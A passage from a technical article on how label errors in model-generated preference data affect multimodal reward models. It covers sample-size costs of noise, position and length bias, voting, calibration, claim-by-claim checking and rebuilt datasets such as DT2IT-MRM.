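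| Random error rate | Labels needed, relative to error-free labels | Error-free labels that would do the work of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 81,000 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 64,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 35% | 11 times | 9,000 |
| 45% | 100 times | 1,000 |

These factors hold only if the errors are independent of one another and of the content, and if every pair has the same error rate. They also grow as preferences become clearer. At q = 0.9, the factor is 2.6 for 10% errors and 5.9 for 20%, although a clear preference takes fewer labels to detect in the first place. The derivation covers a single preference probability, while a neural network shares what it learns across many pairs, so the factors are only a rough planning guide.

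An average error rate can be misleading. The invented annotator in the earlier example was right on 95% of easy pairs, 62% of hard pairs and 88.4% of pairs overall. The overall error rate gives a factor of 1.7, but the error rate on hard pairs gives a factor of 17. Even if all the errors are random, a builder who wants a judge that handles hard pairs needs about ten times as many hard pairs as the average suggests.

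If all errors were random, GPT-4V's labels would be a better buy than human labels as long as GPT-4V's error rate was below about 45%, even if the human labels had no errors. This assumes that human labels cost 125 times as much, as in the comparison by Li and colleagues, and ignores the cost of extra images, responses and training.

### Errors that a judge can learn

Now suppose the annotator favours longer responses. It mislabels 40% of pairs in which the longer response is worse, but only 5% of those in which the longer response is better. If each case makes up half of the dataset, the overall error rate is 22.5%, and the annotator picks the longer response in 67.5% of pairs. With random errors at the same rate, it would pick the longer response in 50%.

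More data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. The measured share would be 67.5% with a margin of error of about 3 points for 1,000 pairs, or 0.3 points for 100,000. A judge that could see only which response was longer would learn to score the longer one 0.73 higher.

Misreadings can do more damage. If an annotator always misses half-hidden chairs, e is 1 for pairs that depend on seeing them and 1 − 2e is −1, so a judge trained on those labels learns the opposite of the true preference. The same happens, more weakly, with any recognisable kind of pair that has an error rate above one half. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly on only 34.5% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, so a judge trained on its labels for similar pairs would tend to learn to prefer the hallucination.

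To learn the annotator's error, the judge has to recognise what the mislabelled pairs have in common. If it can't tell which photographs contain half-hidden chairs, the reversed labels look like scattered mistakes among all the counting pairs. If 10% of the counting pairs have reversed labels, the judge can still learn to prefer correct counts, and may then do better than the annotator.

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter judge that was trained partly on GPT-4o's verdicts and reached a macro average of 70.0% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o. This seems to be a weak example of a judge outperforming its labeller, because the whole lead comes from the general questions, where the judge scored 84.7% and GPT-4o 49.1%. GPT-4o was better on both hallucination and reasoning. The general pairs come from VLFeedback and WildVision,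 and the judge's training data included both datasets. GPT-4o's role in the labelling was also limited, since for much of the new data the better response was an existing reference answer and GPT-4o only picked out model responses that were worse.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Label errors also distort the measured accuracy of the finished judge. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of pairs and the test labels contain 10% independent errors. The judge and the labels agree when both are right (81% of pairs) or both are wrong (1%), so the judge scores 82%. A perfect judge would score 90%. If the builder knows the error rate, they can recover the judge's true accuracy as (0.82 − 0.10)/(1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.90.

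That correction fails when the judge shares the annotator's errors. In general,

measured accuracy = 1 − w − e + 2s

where w is the judge's error rate, e is the error rate of the labels, and s is the share of pairs on which both are wrong.

| Judge's true accuracy | Wrong test labels | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% (independent errors) | 82% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 90% |
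| 90% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.5% (independent errors) | 86% |

The judge in the second row scores higher than the one in the last row, although it makes twice as many mistakes. This can easily happen when a builder splits one model-labelled dataset into training and test parts, because the judge that copies the annotator most closely then scores highest. The test pairs need labels from people or from known answers, even if the training pairs don't have them.

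Zang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they removed training pairs in which the better response was much longer than the other, to stop the judge from equating length with quality. The chat model they trained with the judge got better results without this filter. But they had also found that open-ended benchmarks scored by models such as GPT-4o inflate the scores of overly long answers, so the filter would look like a mistake to anyone using those benchmarks alone.

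### The case for GPT-4V's labels

VLFeedback is among the best cases for letting a model label preference data. Li and colleagues collected responses to instructions about 67,000 images from a pool of 12 models, including GPT-4V, which was also the judge. To save money, they had GPT-4V score four responses on all three criteria in a single request, and it gave reasons for its scores.

Their argument starts from the finding that GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. On another 200 pairs, from prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time and people agreed with each other 69% of the time.

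If two people make independent errors about the same right answer, the formulas above imply that 76% agreement means each is wrong about 14% of the time. GPT-4V agrees with them equally often, so under the same assumptions it has the same error rate. Labels with 14% random errors are each worth about half as much as a perfect label. Under these assumptions, and at GPT-4V's prices, there would be little reason to pay people for labels.

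The weak point is independence, which equal agreement can't establish, as the opening section explained. Li and colleagues list a possible preference for verbose but inaccurate responses as a limitation. They also noticed that helpfulness and visual faithfulness scores had very similar distributions, and suggested that responses that seemed helpful may have got credit for faithfulness too.

The training results are stronger evidence than the agreement figures. The table compares Qwen-VL-Chat before training with versions trained in different ways on the same set of responses. MME tests perception, and MM-Vet tests a mix of skills.

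| Training | MME perception | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,439 | 45.7 |
| DPO with GPT-4V's labels | 1,540 | 49.9 |
| DPO with the longest response labelled better | 1,334 | 46.8 |
| DPO with GPT-4V's own response labelled better | 1,210 | 45.9 |
| Direct training on GPT-4V's responses | 1,583 | 50.7 |

GPT-4V gave its own responses an average score of 4.70 out of 5, while the next-highest model averaged 3.95. Its responses may have deserved the higher score, or GPT-4V may have favoured them. But if the labels had contained only a preference for GPT-4V's responses, the second and fourth rows would look alike. Part of the gap between those rows comes from format, because the model in the fourth row began to write detailed answers where MME requires short ones.

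Copying GPT-4V's responses directly worked slightly better than DPO on these two tests. But it lowered scores on two reasoning tests, while DPO with GPT-4V's labels raised them. DPO also improved the score on a hallucination test from 2.89 to 3.02, even though the answers grew from 22 to 27 words on average.

The amount of data also mattered. Training on less than a fifth of VLFeedback (about 80,000 pairs) made almost no difference. As the data increased from a fifth to the full dataset, the MM-Vet score rose from 45.1 to 49.9 and showed no sign of levelling off. Noisy labels could explain this pattern, but so could the model needing more training steps.

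Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4V's labels with human ones by training one model on the 1,400 human-labelled examples of RLHF-V and another on 1,400 GPT-4V-labelled pairs from VLFeedback. The VLFeedback pairs improved perception and MM-Vet scores. The human-labelled examples reduced hallucinations but lowered the MM-Vet score and MME's cognition score. The researchers attribute this to the narrow scope of the human data, which they say is due to how long human annotation takes.

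That is a fair argument for broad coverage, but it doesn't show that GPT-4V labels pairs as accurately as people do. The two datasets have different prompts, and RLHF-V targets only hallucination. For VLFeedback, the researchers also paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, the pairs an annotator is least likely to get wrong.

### LLaVA-Critic's mixed training data

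Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-Critic*, used model labels to train judges. The format test described earlier used two of these judges. The training data has about 113,000 samples:

| Material | Samples | Source of the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses with scores | 72,782 | GPT-4o |
| VLFeedback pairs with clearly different scores | 20,000 | GPT-4V |
| VLFeedback pairs with equal scores | 5,000 | GPT-4V |
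| Pairs from LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | People |
| Pairs from RLHF-V | 5,700 | People, who corrected the worse response |

GPT-4o scored each single response and justified the score, using scoring prompts from seven existing benchmarks. For the pairs, the researchers told GPT-4o which response was better and asked it to explain why. If a label was wrong, the judge therefore trained on both the label and an argument for it.

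The researchers kept VLFeedback pairs only if the average scores differed by more than 0.6. Those averages move in steps of a third of a point, so this rule drops pairs separated by a single point on one criterion. It should remove many random errors, but a badly misread response can still win by a wide margin.

The next table compares the trained judges with the LLaVA-OneVision models they started from. The last two columns come from the human judgements in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, which the training data did not include.

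| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4o's scores | Correlation with human scores | Pair accuracy, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.364 | 0.151 | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, 53,000 samples | 0.712 | 0.312 | 67.5% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, 113,000 samples | 0.732 | 0.314 | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.634 | 0.287 | 70.1% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 0.393 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.439 | 73.6% |

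Training mostly on model labels more than doubled the smaller judge's correlation with people, so those labels carried information about human judgement. Doubling the data raised the correlation with GPT-4o by 0.020 and the correlation with people by only 0.002. This would happen if the extra labels mainly taught the judge to imitate the annotator. But the differences are small, and pair accuracy still rose by 1.4 points.

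Xiong and colleagues then used their judge to label new pairs. LLaVA-OneVision-7B wrote five responses to each prompt, and the judge compared them in all 20 ordered pairs. The best and worst responses became a preference pair for DPO, and the researchers repeated the process for three rounds. The table shows four of their six tests.

| Judge that labelled the pairs | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench |
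|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 90.7 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, not trained to judge | 98.6 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.79 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, trained on human labels | 97.5 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 100.3 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.91 |

LLaVA-Critic beat the reward model trained on human labels in five of the six tests, and its 72-billion-parameter version beat it in all six. Using GPT-4o for the same labelling would have cost about $690. This is a good reason for a builder with a small budget to use an open judge trained largely on model labels.

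The LLaVA-Critic result is weaker evidence that model labels are better than human ones, because LLaVA-Critic also trained on LLaVA-RLHF's human pairs. GPT models score at least four of the six tests, and LLaVA-Critic's training included the judging prompts for those four. Errors that LLaVA-Critic shares with the GPT judges could therefore have raised its results. Most of the improvement also appeared when the original model labelled its own responses without being trained as a judge.

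### What the comparisons of datasets can show

When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on one dataset at a time for BaseReward, average accuracy varied widely, as the opening section described. The results by category show that the model learned different things from each dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with hallucination and reasoning taken from VL-RewardBench and the other two categories from Multimodal RewardBench.

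| Training data | Pairs | Hallucination | Reasoning | General preference | Safety and bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 92.4 | 55.4 | 49.2 | 81.7 |
| MMPR | 2 million | 95.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 97.7 |
| R1-Reward's collection | 200,000 | 78.4 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 38.2 |
| UltraFeedback, widest score gaps (text only) | 63,000 | 62.6 | 59.8 | 57.3 | 60.2 |

Judges trained on RLAIF-V and MMPR were excellent at judging hallucination but predicted general preferences no better than chance, even though MMPR has two million pairs. RLAIF-V's high hallucination score is partly due to its overlap with the benchmark. Random label errors can reduce a judge's accuracy to 50%, but they can't push it reliably lower. Something in R1-Reward's collection, which includes VLFeedback, must therefore have given the judge that scored 38.2% a preference that was wrong for those questions.

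A comparison within UltraFeedback comes closest to isolating the effect of label quality. A judge trained on all 300,000 pairs averaged 71.7% on the multimodal benchmarks and 75.3% on the text benchmarks. One trained on only the 63,000 pairs with the widest score gaps averaged 71.5% and 76.9%. A wide gap probably means fewer wrong labels, which would explain why training on a fifth of the data worked about as well. But the two sets also differ in how obvious the better response is, and training may not require 300,000 pairs anyway.

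Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, filtered labels more directly. They started with 414,200 pairs from seven datasets and kept the 321,300 whose labels three large models all confirmed. They did not train a judge on the unfiltered pairs for comparison, so the benefit of the filter is unknown. In a separate test, they held the number of pairs at 200,000 and varied the detail of the labels and the design of the judge, but not the share of wrong labels. A judge trained on one overall preference per pair had a macro average of 60.9% on VL-RewardBench, while their full method, which also used preferences on specific qualities such as object location or counting, reached 70.0%.

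None of these studies changes the share of wrong labels while keeping the pairs the same, so the sample-size factors above remain untested on multimodal judges. A builder with a few thousand checked pairs could run the missing experiment by training three judges:

1. Train one on the correct labels.
2. Train another after reversing 20% of the labels at random.
3. Train the last after reversing the same number of labels, but only in pairs whose worse response is longer.

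If all three are then tested on the same human-labeled data, the gap between the first two measures the harm from random errors, and the gap between the last two measures the extra harm from a preference for length.

### From judge accuracy to better answers

A less accurate judge matters only if it leads to worse results in practice. One common use of a judge is Best-of-N, which generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the judge prefers. For VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues had two small models write eight responses to each question in MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level knowledge, and six judge models choose among them. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

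Across the six judges, accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated strongly with the improvement from Best-of-N, at 0.946 for one answering model and 0.914 for the other. But with only six judges, the 95% intervals are wide, about 0.58 to 0.99 and 0.40 to 0.99 by a standard approximation. The two results also aren't independent, because both use the same judges.

Part of the correlation may come from the choice of test. MMMU-Pro also supplied some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, and its questions have known answers. A strong model can solve such a question itself and pick the response that matches its answer, but this helps less when answers are open-ended. The six judges were also existing models of different strengths, rather than copies of one model trained on labels of different quality.

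Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a judge with lower benchmark accuracy can be more useful for training. On Multimodal RewardBench, BaseReward scored 72.8% and R1-Reward, another 7-billion-parameter judge, scored 82.2%. But when each judge supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, the model trained with BaseReward did better on seven of nine measures. BaseReward was the more accurate judge on VL-RewardBench, so whether accuracy seems to predict usefulness can depend on the benchmark.

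Systematic errors are a particular risk in Best-of-N because a larger set of responses is more likely to include one that the judge wrongly prefers. Suppose one response in ten contains an invented detail, and the judge always ranks such responses above the rest. A randomly chosen response has a 10% chance of containing an invented detail, but the one the judge picks from eight has a 57% chance. A builder who plans to use a judge this way should measure its accuracy on pairs and also have people check the responses it selects at the same N.

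## Reducing errors when a model does the labelling

Dataset builders who find errors in a model's labels can remove some of them before training a judge. Methods range from asking the same model the same question again, which takes the least work, to relabelling whole datasets, which takes the most. The reported gains are hard to compare because some researchers checked labels against human judgments, some tested a judge on a benchmark, and others examined the answers of a model trained afterwards. Better labels should improve all three measures, but a benchmark score can also rise because the training data resembles the test.

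### Judging each pair in both orders

The model compares each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time, and the dataset builder keeps the label only if the same response wins both times. This removes labels that depend on the order of the responses.

Suppose a model picks the first response regardless of content on 30% of pairs. It judges the other 70% consistently and gets 80% of them right. If the better response comes first half the time, then

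accuracy in one order = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.71

With the swap, the model gives conflicting labels on the 30%, so the builder drops those pairs. The remaining labels are 80% accurate and cover 70% of the pairs. The table shows the results for 10,000 pairs. The last column uses the formula from the previous section to convert the number of noisy labels into an equivalent number of error-free ones, assuming the errors are random.

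| Method | Model calls | Labels | Wrong labels | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| Both orders, contradictions dropped | 20,000 | 7,000 | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| One order, twice as many pairs | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,800 | 3,500 |

Dropping 3,000 labels leaves the builder with more information, because the labels chosen by position only added noise. But the same 20,000 calls would provide more information if each labelled a different pair. Swapping the response order is therefore most useful when pairs are scarce or the labels are for a test set.

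Judging in one order is safe only if the builder shuffles the responses. If the better response always came first, the invented model would appear to be 86% accurate. According to *DT2IT-MRM*, the published evaluation of R1-Reward made this mistake. When the researchers retested R1-Reward, it scored 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with the 82.2% in the previous section. Part of the drop may be because R1-Reward often repeated itself until no verdict could be extracted. Still, the earlier finding that BaseReward was better for training despite scoring lower on this benchmark now looks doubtful.

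Showing a model each pair of responses in both orders, and dropping the pairs where its preference changes, does not remove the errors it makes in both orders. It can also make the dataset easier, since a model probably relies on position most often when two responses are hard to tell apart. Builders should therefore check which kinds of pairs they drop.

### Taking a majority vote

Extra calls can also provide several verdicts on each pair, with the majority deciding the label. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of seven is right with probability

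Σ C(7,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(7−k), for k from 4 to 7

Here C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of seven. For p = 0.603, the result is 0.716.

Li and colleagues tested repeated voting on VL-RewardBench, shuffling the responses before each vote. GPT-4o's macro average accuracy rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, a gain of 2.4 points. If the votes had been independent, the gain would have been 11 points. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy hardly changed. With five votes instead of one, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for Qwen2-VL-72B and 2.6 points for Molmo-72B.

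The votes aren't independent, because a model that misreads an image once will often misread it again. GPT-4o's results would fit a model that is always right on 47% of pairs, always wrong on 31%, and right 60% of the time on the other 22%. Accuracy would then be 60.3% with one vote and 62.7% with seven, and no number of votes could raise it above 69%. Other splits would fit too, but in all of them the model makes the same mistake nearly every time on many pairs.

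Some models probably got worse with voting because they were usually wrong on many of these pairs, and voting pushes accuracy further from 50%. Voting doesn't fix position bias either. If a model always picks the first response and the order is randomized for each vote, each vote is right half the time, and so is the majority.

The benchmark contains unusually many repeated errors, so voting may work better on ordinary data, but seven calls per pair is a lot for a gain of 2.4 points. The margin of the vote may be more useful than the winner, since a 4–3 result shows that the label is close to a guess. A 7–0 result is much weaker evidence that the label is right. In the split above, the model would be wrong on 40% of the pairs where its verdict never changes.

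### Checking one claim at a time

Smaller questions can help where repeating the whole question does not. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, had open models label preference data by checking each factual claim in a response separately:

1. One model writes several responses to the same prompt, with the same settings but different random seeds. The responses therefore have a similar style, and a judge can't learn to prefer one model's way of writing.
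2. A language model splits each response into short factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question.
3. A multimodal model answers each question about the image. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", it rejects the claim.
4. The response with fewer rejected claims becomes the better one. Ties produce no pair.

For the dining room, answer B would lead to questions such as "Does the dining room have three chairs?" and "Is there a vase of flowers on the table?" A "no" to the chair question counts against B, and a "yes" to the vase question can't offset it. But an annotator that misses the half-hidden chair will accept "three" and reject "four", so it will still prefer B.

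Yu and colleagues compared this method with asking for an overall score, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the resulting pairs with DPO. In the table, agreement is the share of pairs in which people judged the chosen response at least as good as the other. The third column is the share of image descriptions that mention objects not in the picture, and the last is accuracy on yes-or-no questions from AMBER, a hallucination test.

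| Source of the labels | Agreement with people | Descriptions with invented objects | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, whole response | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| OmniLMM-12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4V (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |

This is unusually good evidence, because both the labels and the trained model improved when the researchers changed only the judging method. Training on labels from whole-response scores barely helped, while training on the same model's claim-by-claim labels cut invented objects by more than half. The comparison with GPT-4V is less controlled, because VLFeedback's responses came from other models, whose mistakes differ from LLaVA's.

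The agreement figures look more precise than they probably are. The three figures for open models correspond exactly to 20, 29 and 27 out of 30, so people may have checked only about 30 pairs per method. Counting equally good responses as agreement also raises the figures. VLFeedback gets 92.3% here, while the VLFeedback paper reported 76% agreement between GPT-4V and people.

The accuracy of the labels also depends on how the claims are combined. The supplement to the conference version, *RLAIF-V* (2025), compares using the number of rejected claims with using their percentage. Labels based on the count agreed with people 96.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for labels based on the percentage. A percentage favours padded responses, since two errors among ten claims look better than one error among two. But a count can favour responses that make very few claims, because they have less to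 get wrong. To limit this, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs with very short preferred responses until the average difference in length was less than one word.

Even when responses are the same length, the method measures only factual errors, so it doesn't reward a useful explanation or penalise a missing one. This fits the previous section's finding that a judge trained on RLAIF-V was excellent on hallucination but no better than chance on general preference. The answering models show a similar imbalance. After four rounds of labelling and training, LLaVA-1.5-7B invented objects in 10.5% of its descriptions, compared with 12.6% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B, which had labelled its data. But in an overall comparison with GPT-4V's answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B won only 22.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for LLaVA-NeXT.

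A response with eight claims needs about ten calls: one to split it into claims, one to write the questions and eight to answer them. A pair of responses needs about 20, though most of these require only a "yes" or "no" answer. Collecting the data for the four rounds, with 4,000 prompts in each, took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors, and training took another six hours.

### Combining prompts to measure confidence

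A builder who knew which labels were likely to be wrong could drop them or send them to people. This requires calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are right. In the 2025 conference paper *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues tried to get calibrated confidence from GPT-4o by asking the same question in several wordings.

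Their method groups images by visual similarity and learns how much to trust each wording for each group. It learns these weights from a few pairs with human labels, favouring wordings that gave the correct answers high probability. An added term keeps the weights spread out unless one wording is clearly better. For a new pair, the confidence in a verdict is

p(verdict) = Σ over groups: p(group) × Σ over prompts: weight(group, prompt) × p(verdict given prompt)

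If an image belongs entirely to one group, and two prompts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give response A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the combined confidence in A is 0.81.

The researchers tested this on 14,400 pairs of AI-generated images that people had compared. The table shows results with ten prompts and 20 labelled pairs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The last column comes from a separate test on pairs of images that an unbiased judge should consider equal, so the ideal confidence is 50%.

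| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence when neither is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | 66.7% | 0.260 | 83.9% |
| Best prompt on the 20 labelled pairs | 81.2% | 0.127 | 83.1% |
| Plain average of ten prompts | 80.4% | 0.142 | 65.6% |
| Weights that ignore the image | 81.0% | 0.114 | 71.5% |
| Weights that depend on the image | 82.0% | 0.091 | 70.5% |

If accuracy is the only goal, the ensemble is hardly worth ten calls per pair. Using 20 labelled pairs to choose the best prompt raised accuracy by 14.5 points over a randomly chosen prompt, and the full ensemble added only another 0.8. Dataset builders should therefore compare a few prompt wordings on labelled pairs before trying anything more elaborate.

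The evidence for using the ensemble as a filter is stronger. When the researchers kept only verdicts above a confidence threshold, the ensemble had the lowest error rate of the methods, whatever share of pairs they kept. But it was about 70% confident on pairs where neither image was better, so the threshold must be well above 70% to exclude these ties. The plain average was less confident on ties and needs no labelled pairs.

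Calibration also describes verdicts only on average. If all ten wordings lead GPT-4o to miss the half-hidden chair, the ensemble will confidently choose the wrong answer, even if its other verdicts with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Slyman and colleagues measured the quality of labels for pairs of images, not pairs of answers, and did not train a model on them. Their method also needs an annotator that reveals its probabilities.

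### Writing down the evidence before the verdict

Judges can also ignore the image because they start comparing responses before examining it. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) requires a judge to describe the images, list the claims in each response, and check each claim against the description. The judge then assesses the responses and scores them from 1 to 10, with no ties. Kumar, Feng and Tang argue that models pay less attention to an image as they write more text, so the description should come first.

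On the untrained model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, this prompt raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. Each test used 500 pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2, so the second gain is only eight or nine more correct verdicts and could be chance. The prompt needs only one call per pair, but the output is much longer. It won't correct a misreading of the image. If the judge miscounts the chairs and writes "three chairs" in its description, it will then reject a response that gives the correct number. Chen and colleagues found that extra reasoning steps made GPT-4V a worse judge, so dataset builders should test this prompt before adopting it.

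Kumar and colleagues then trained the model on 70,000 pairs, with one reward for correct verdicts and another for verdicts that didn't depend on the order of the responses. To test for order dependence, they swapped the two responses and every reference to them in the model's notes. The model then continued from the edited notes, writing a new assessment and new scores, and earned the second reward if it still preferred the same response. The model picked the two responses nearly equally often when trained with this reward, compared with picking response A about twice as often as response B without it. The correct answers were evenly split between A and B.

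This moves the cost of order swapping from labelling to training. The table shows accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, in per cent.

| Judge | Image generation | Image editing | Mixed text and pictures | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, before training | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |

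MJ1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is too small to show that it is the better judge overall. MJ1 scores higher on image generation and editing, which account for 50,000 of its training pairs (the other 20,000 came from RLAIF-V), but lower on the other two tasks. Gemini scores higher on reasoning, so it is probably the better choice for labelling ordinary answers about images.

The 18.5-point gain in benchmark accuracy over the original model is large, but the paper doesn't show how much came from the evidence steps, the order reward or simply the training pairs. Kumar and colleagues did not label a new dataset with MJ1 or train another model on its verdicts.

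### Rebuilding preference data from the start

*DT2IT-MRM* combines several of these remedies in one large project. It first identifies three problems with how existing datasets were made. In MM-RLHF, people ranked answers from a fixed set of models, so the winners often came from the stronger models and a judge could learn to recognise their style. Other datasets contain mostly obvious differences, which teach a judge little about close calls. Some, such as VLFeedback, were labelled without reference answers.

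To avoid these problems, the researchers built new pairs in five steps:

1. They collected prompts with reference answers, covering image understanding, reasoning and safety.
2. For each prompt, one model picked at random from a pool of six wrote all the responses.
3. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model of December 2025, saw the responses together with the reference answer. It wrote its own answer, decided how much each of six criteria should count, and scored every response from 0 to 10 on each.
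4. If all the responses were poor, another model wrote a better one with the help of the reference answer. If all were good, the original model wrote worse ones from a noisy copy of the image.
5. GPT-5.2 scored each response again by itself. The researchers kept a pair only if both rounds of scoring put it in the same order.

Scoring four responses takes five calls per prompt. The final check removed 68,000 of 405,000 pairs (17%), and training a judge on the remaining pairs raised its accuracy across three benchmarks from 76.9% to 78.7%. Comparing joint scores with separate ones catches some of the errors that order swapping would catch, along with pairs that were too close for GPT-5.2 to judge consistently. The comparison misses errors that appear in both rounds, including any that come from a wrong reference answer.

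The researchers also trained judges on equal numbers of old and new pairs. The table shows accuracy across the three benchmarks.

| Existing dataset | Pairs | Trained on the existing dataset | Trained on as many new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 73.2% | 78.5% |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| MMPR | 337,000 | 65.9% | 78.7% |

The new pairs gave better results in every comparison, and 50,000 of them did almost as well as 337,000. Some of the advantage must come from the newer annotator and the prompts, so the five steps don't account for all of it.

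The finished judge, which has 8 billion parameters and also trained on the older data described below, scored 80.5%, while GPT-5.2 scored 74.1% on the same benchmarks. The smaller judge could outperform GPT-5.2 partly because GPT-5.2 had reference answers when it labelled the data but not when it judged the benchmarks. This is a strong reason for dataset builders to collect prompts with known answers wherever possible.

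### Correcting labels in older datasets

The researchers then cleaned five existing datasets, including VLFeedback, RLAIF-V and MM-RLHF. Several reward models voted on every pair. Among the labels that these models disagreed with on balance, the researchers reversed the half with the strongest disagreement. They then kept every label that matched the verdict of the judge they had trained on the new data. For the remaining pairs, several multimodal models voted with the two responses shown in both orders, and the researchers removed pairs with tied votes.

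A new judge was trained on the cleaned data and helped to clean the whole collection again. Two rounds of this required four training runs after the first judge, but avoided many calls to large models, because those were used only for the disputed pairs.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 470,000 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 84.7 | 79.4 |
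| New data and older datasets, uncleaned | 942,000 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 92.9 | 75.5 |
| New data and older datasets, cleaned | 929,000 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 80.5 |

The new data includes 133,000 pairs that the researchers adapted from human comparisons of AI-generated images. Adding the older datasets without cleaning them doubled the data and made the judge worse overall. Cleaning reduced the total by only about 13,000 pairs, so most of the five-point difference between the last two rows probably comes from corrected labels. This is close to the missing experiment described in the previous section, which would keep the same pairs and change only the labels. But the paper doesn't report how many labels changed, and the judge's training procedure also differed.

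The benefit also varies between tests. Multimodal RewardBench supplies 77% of the test pairs, so it largely determines the results in the last column. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the uncleaned data gave the best result, perhaps because this small test of 170 pairs resembles the original MM-RLHF data.

Cleaning labels with models can also spread the errors that models share. A vote among the four small models that filtered pairs for VL-RewardBench would have reversed 932 labels that people confirmed as correct. The reward models in *DT2IT-MRM* are stronger, but they could also reverse a correct label from a person who had noticed the half-hidden chair. The later checks might not restore the label, because a judge with the same weakness would agree with the reversal.

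When the finished judge labelled pairs for DPO, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild rose from 78.7 to 84.6, compared with 82.5 and 80.6 with two other reward models. The judge was also better than either of them at picking the best of four responses. But the researchers ran these tests only on the finished judge, and measured the effect of each step only by benchmark accuracy. They report no human check of the corrected labels. A builder who copies the procedure can add one by having people judge about 200 of the reversed pairs, without showing them either label, before training on the rest.

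## Building pairs whose better answer is known in advance

The remedies so far still rely on a model to decide which answer is better. A dataset builder can avoid this by adding an error to a copy of a good answer, because the altered copy is then known to be the worse one. Adding an error also seems easier for a model than finding one. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which wrote the errors for MR. Judge, picks the better answer in only 58.8% of VL-RewardBench's pairs. A judge less than a quarter of its size, trained on those errors, picks the better answer in 75.5%.

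The labels depend on the assumptions that the original is better than the copy and that the judge cannot recognise the copy by anything except the error.

### From a reference answer to a multiple-choice question

Pi and colleagues started with about 100,000 questions from public datasets of charts, science diagrams, geometry problems and photographs, each with a reference answer. For the dining room, the reference would be answer A, "There are four chairs, all around the table."

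Qwen2.5-VL-32B receives the image, the question and the reference answer. It selects which of four kinds of error would be most likely for that example, then rewrites the answer to include an error of that kind. The table illustrates each kind with invented answers.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Possible answer about the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The answer misreads the image | "There are three chairs, all around the table." |
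| Incompleteness | The answer leaves out something important | "There are chairs around the table." |
| Incorrect reasoning | A calculation or inference fails | "There are two chairs on each side of the table, so there are five." |
| Incorrect knowledge | A general fact is false | "There are four chairs, the legal minimum for a dining room." |

The model writes four wrong answers to each question. For a counting question, most of these would probably contain hallucinations, so several might differ from each other only in the number.

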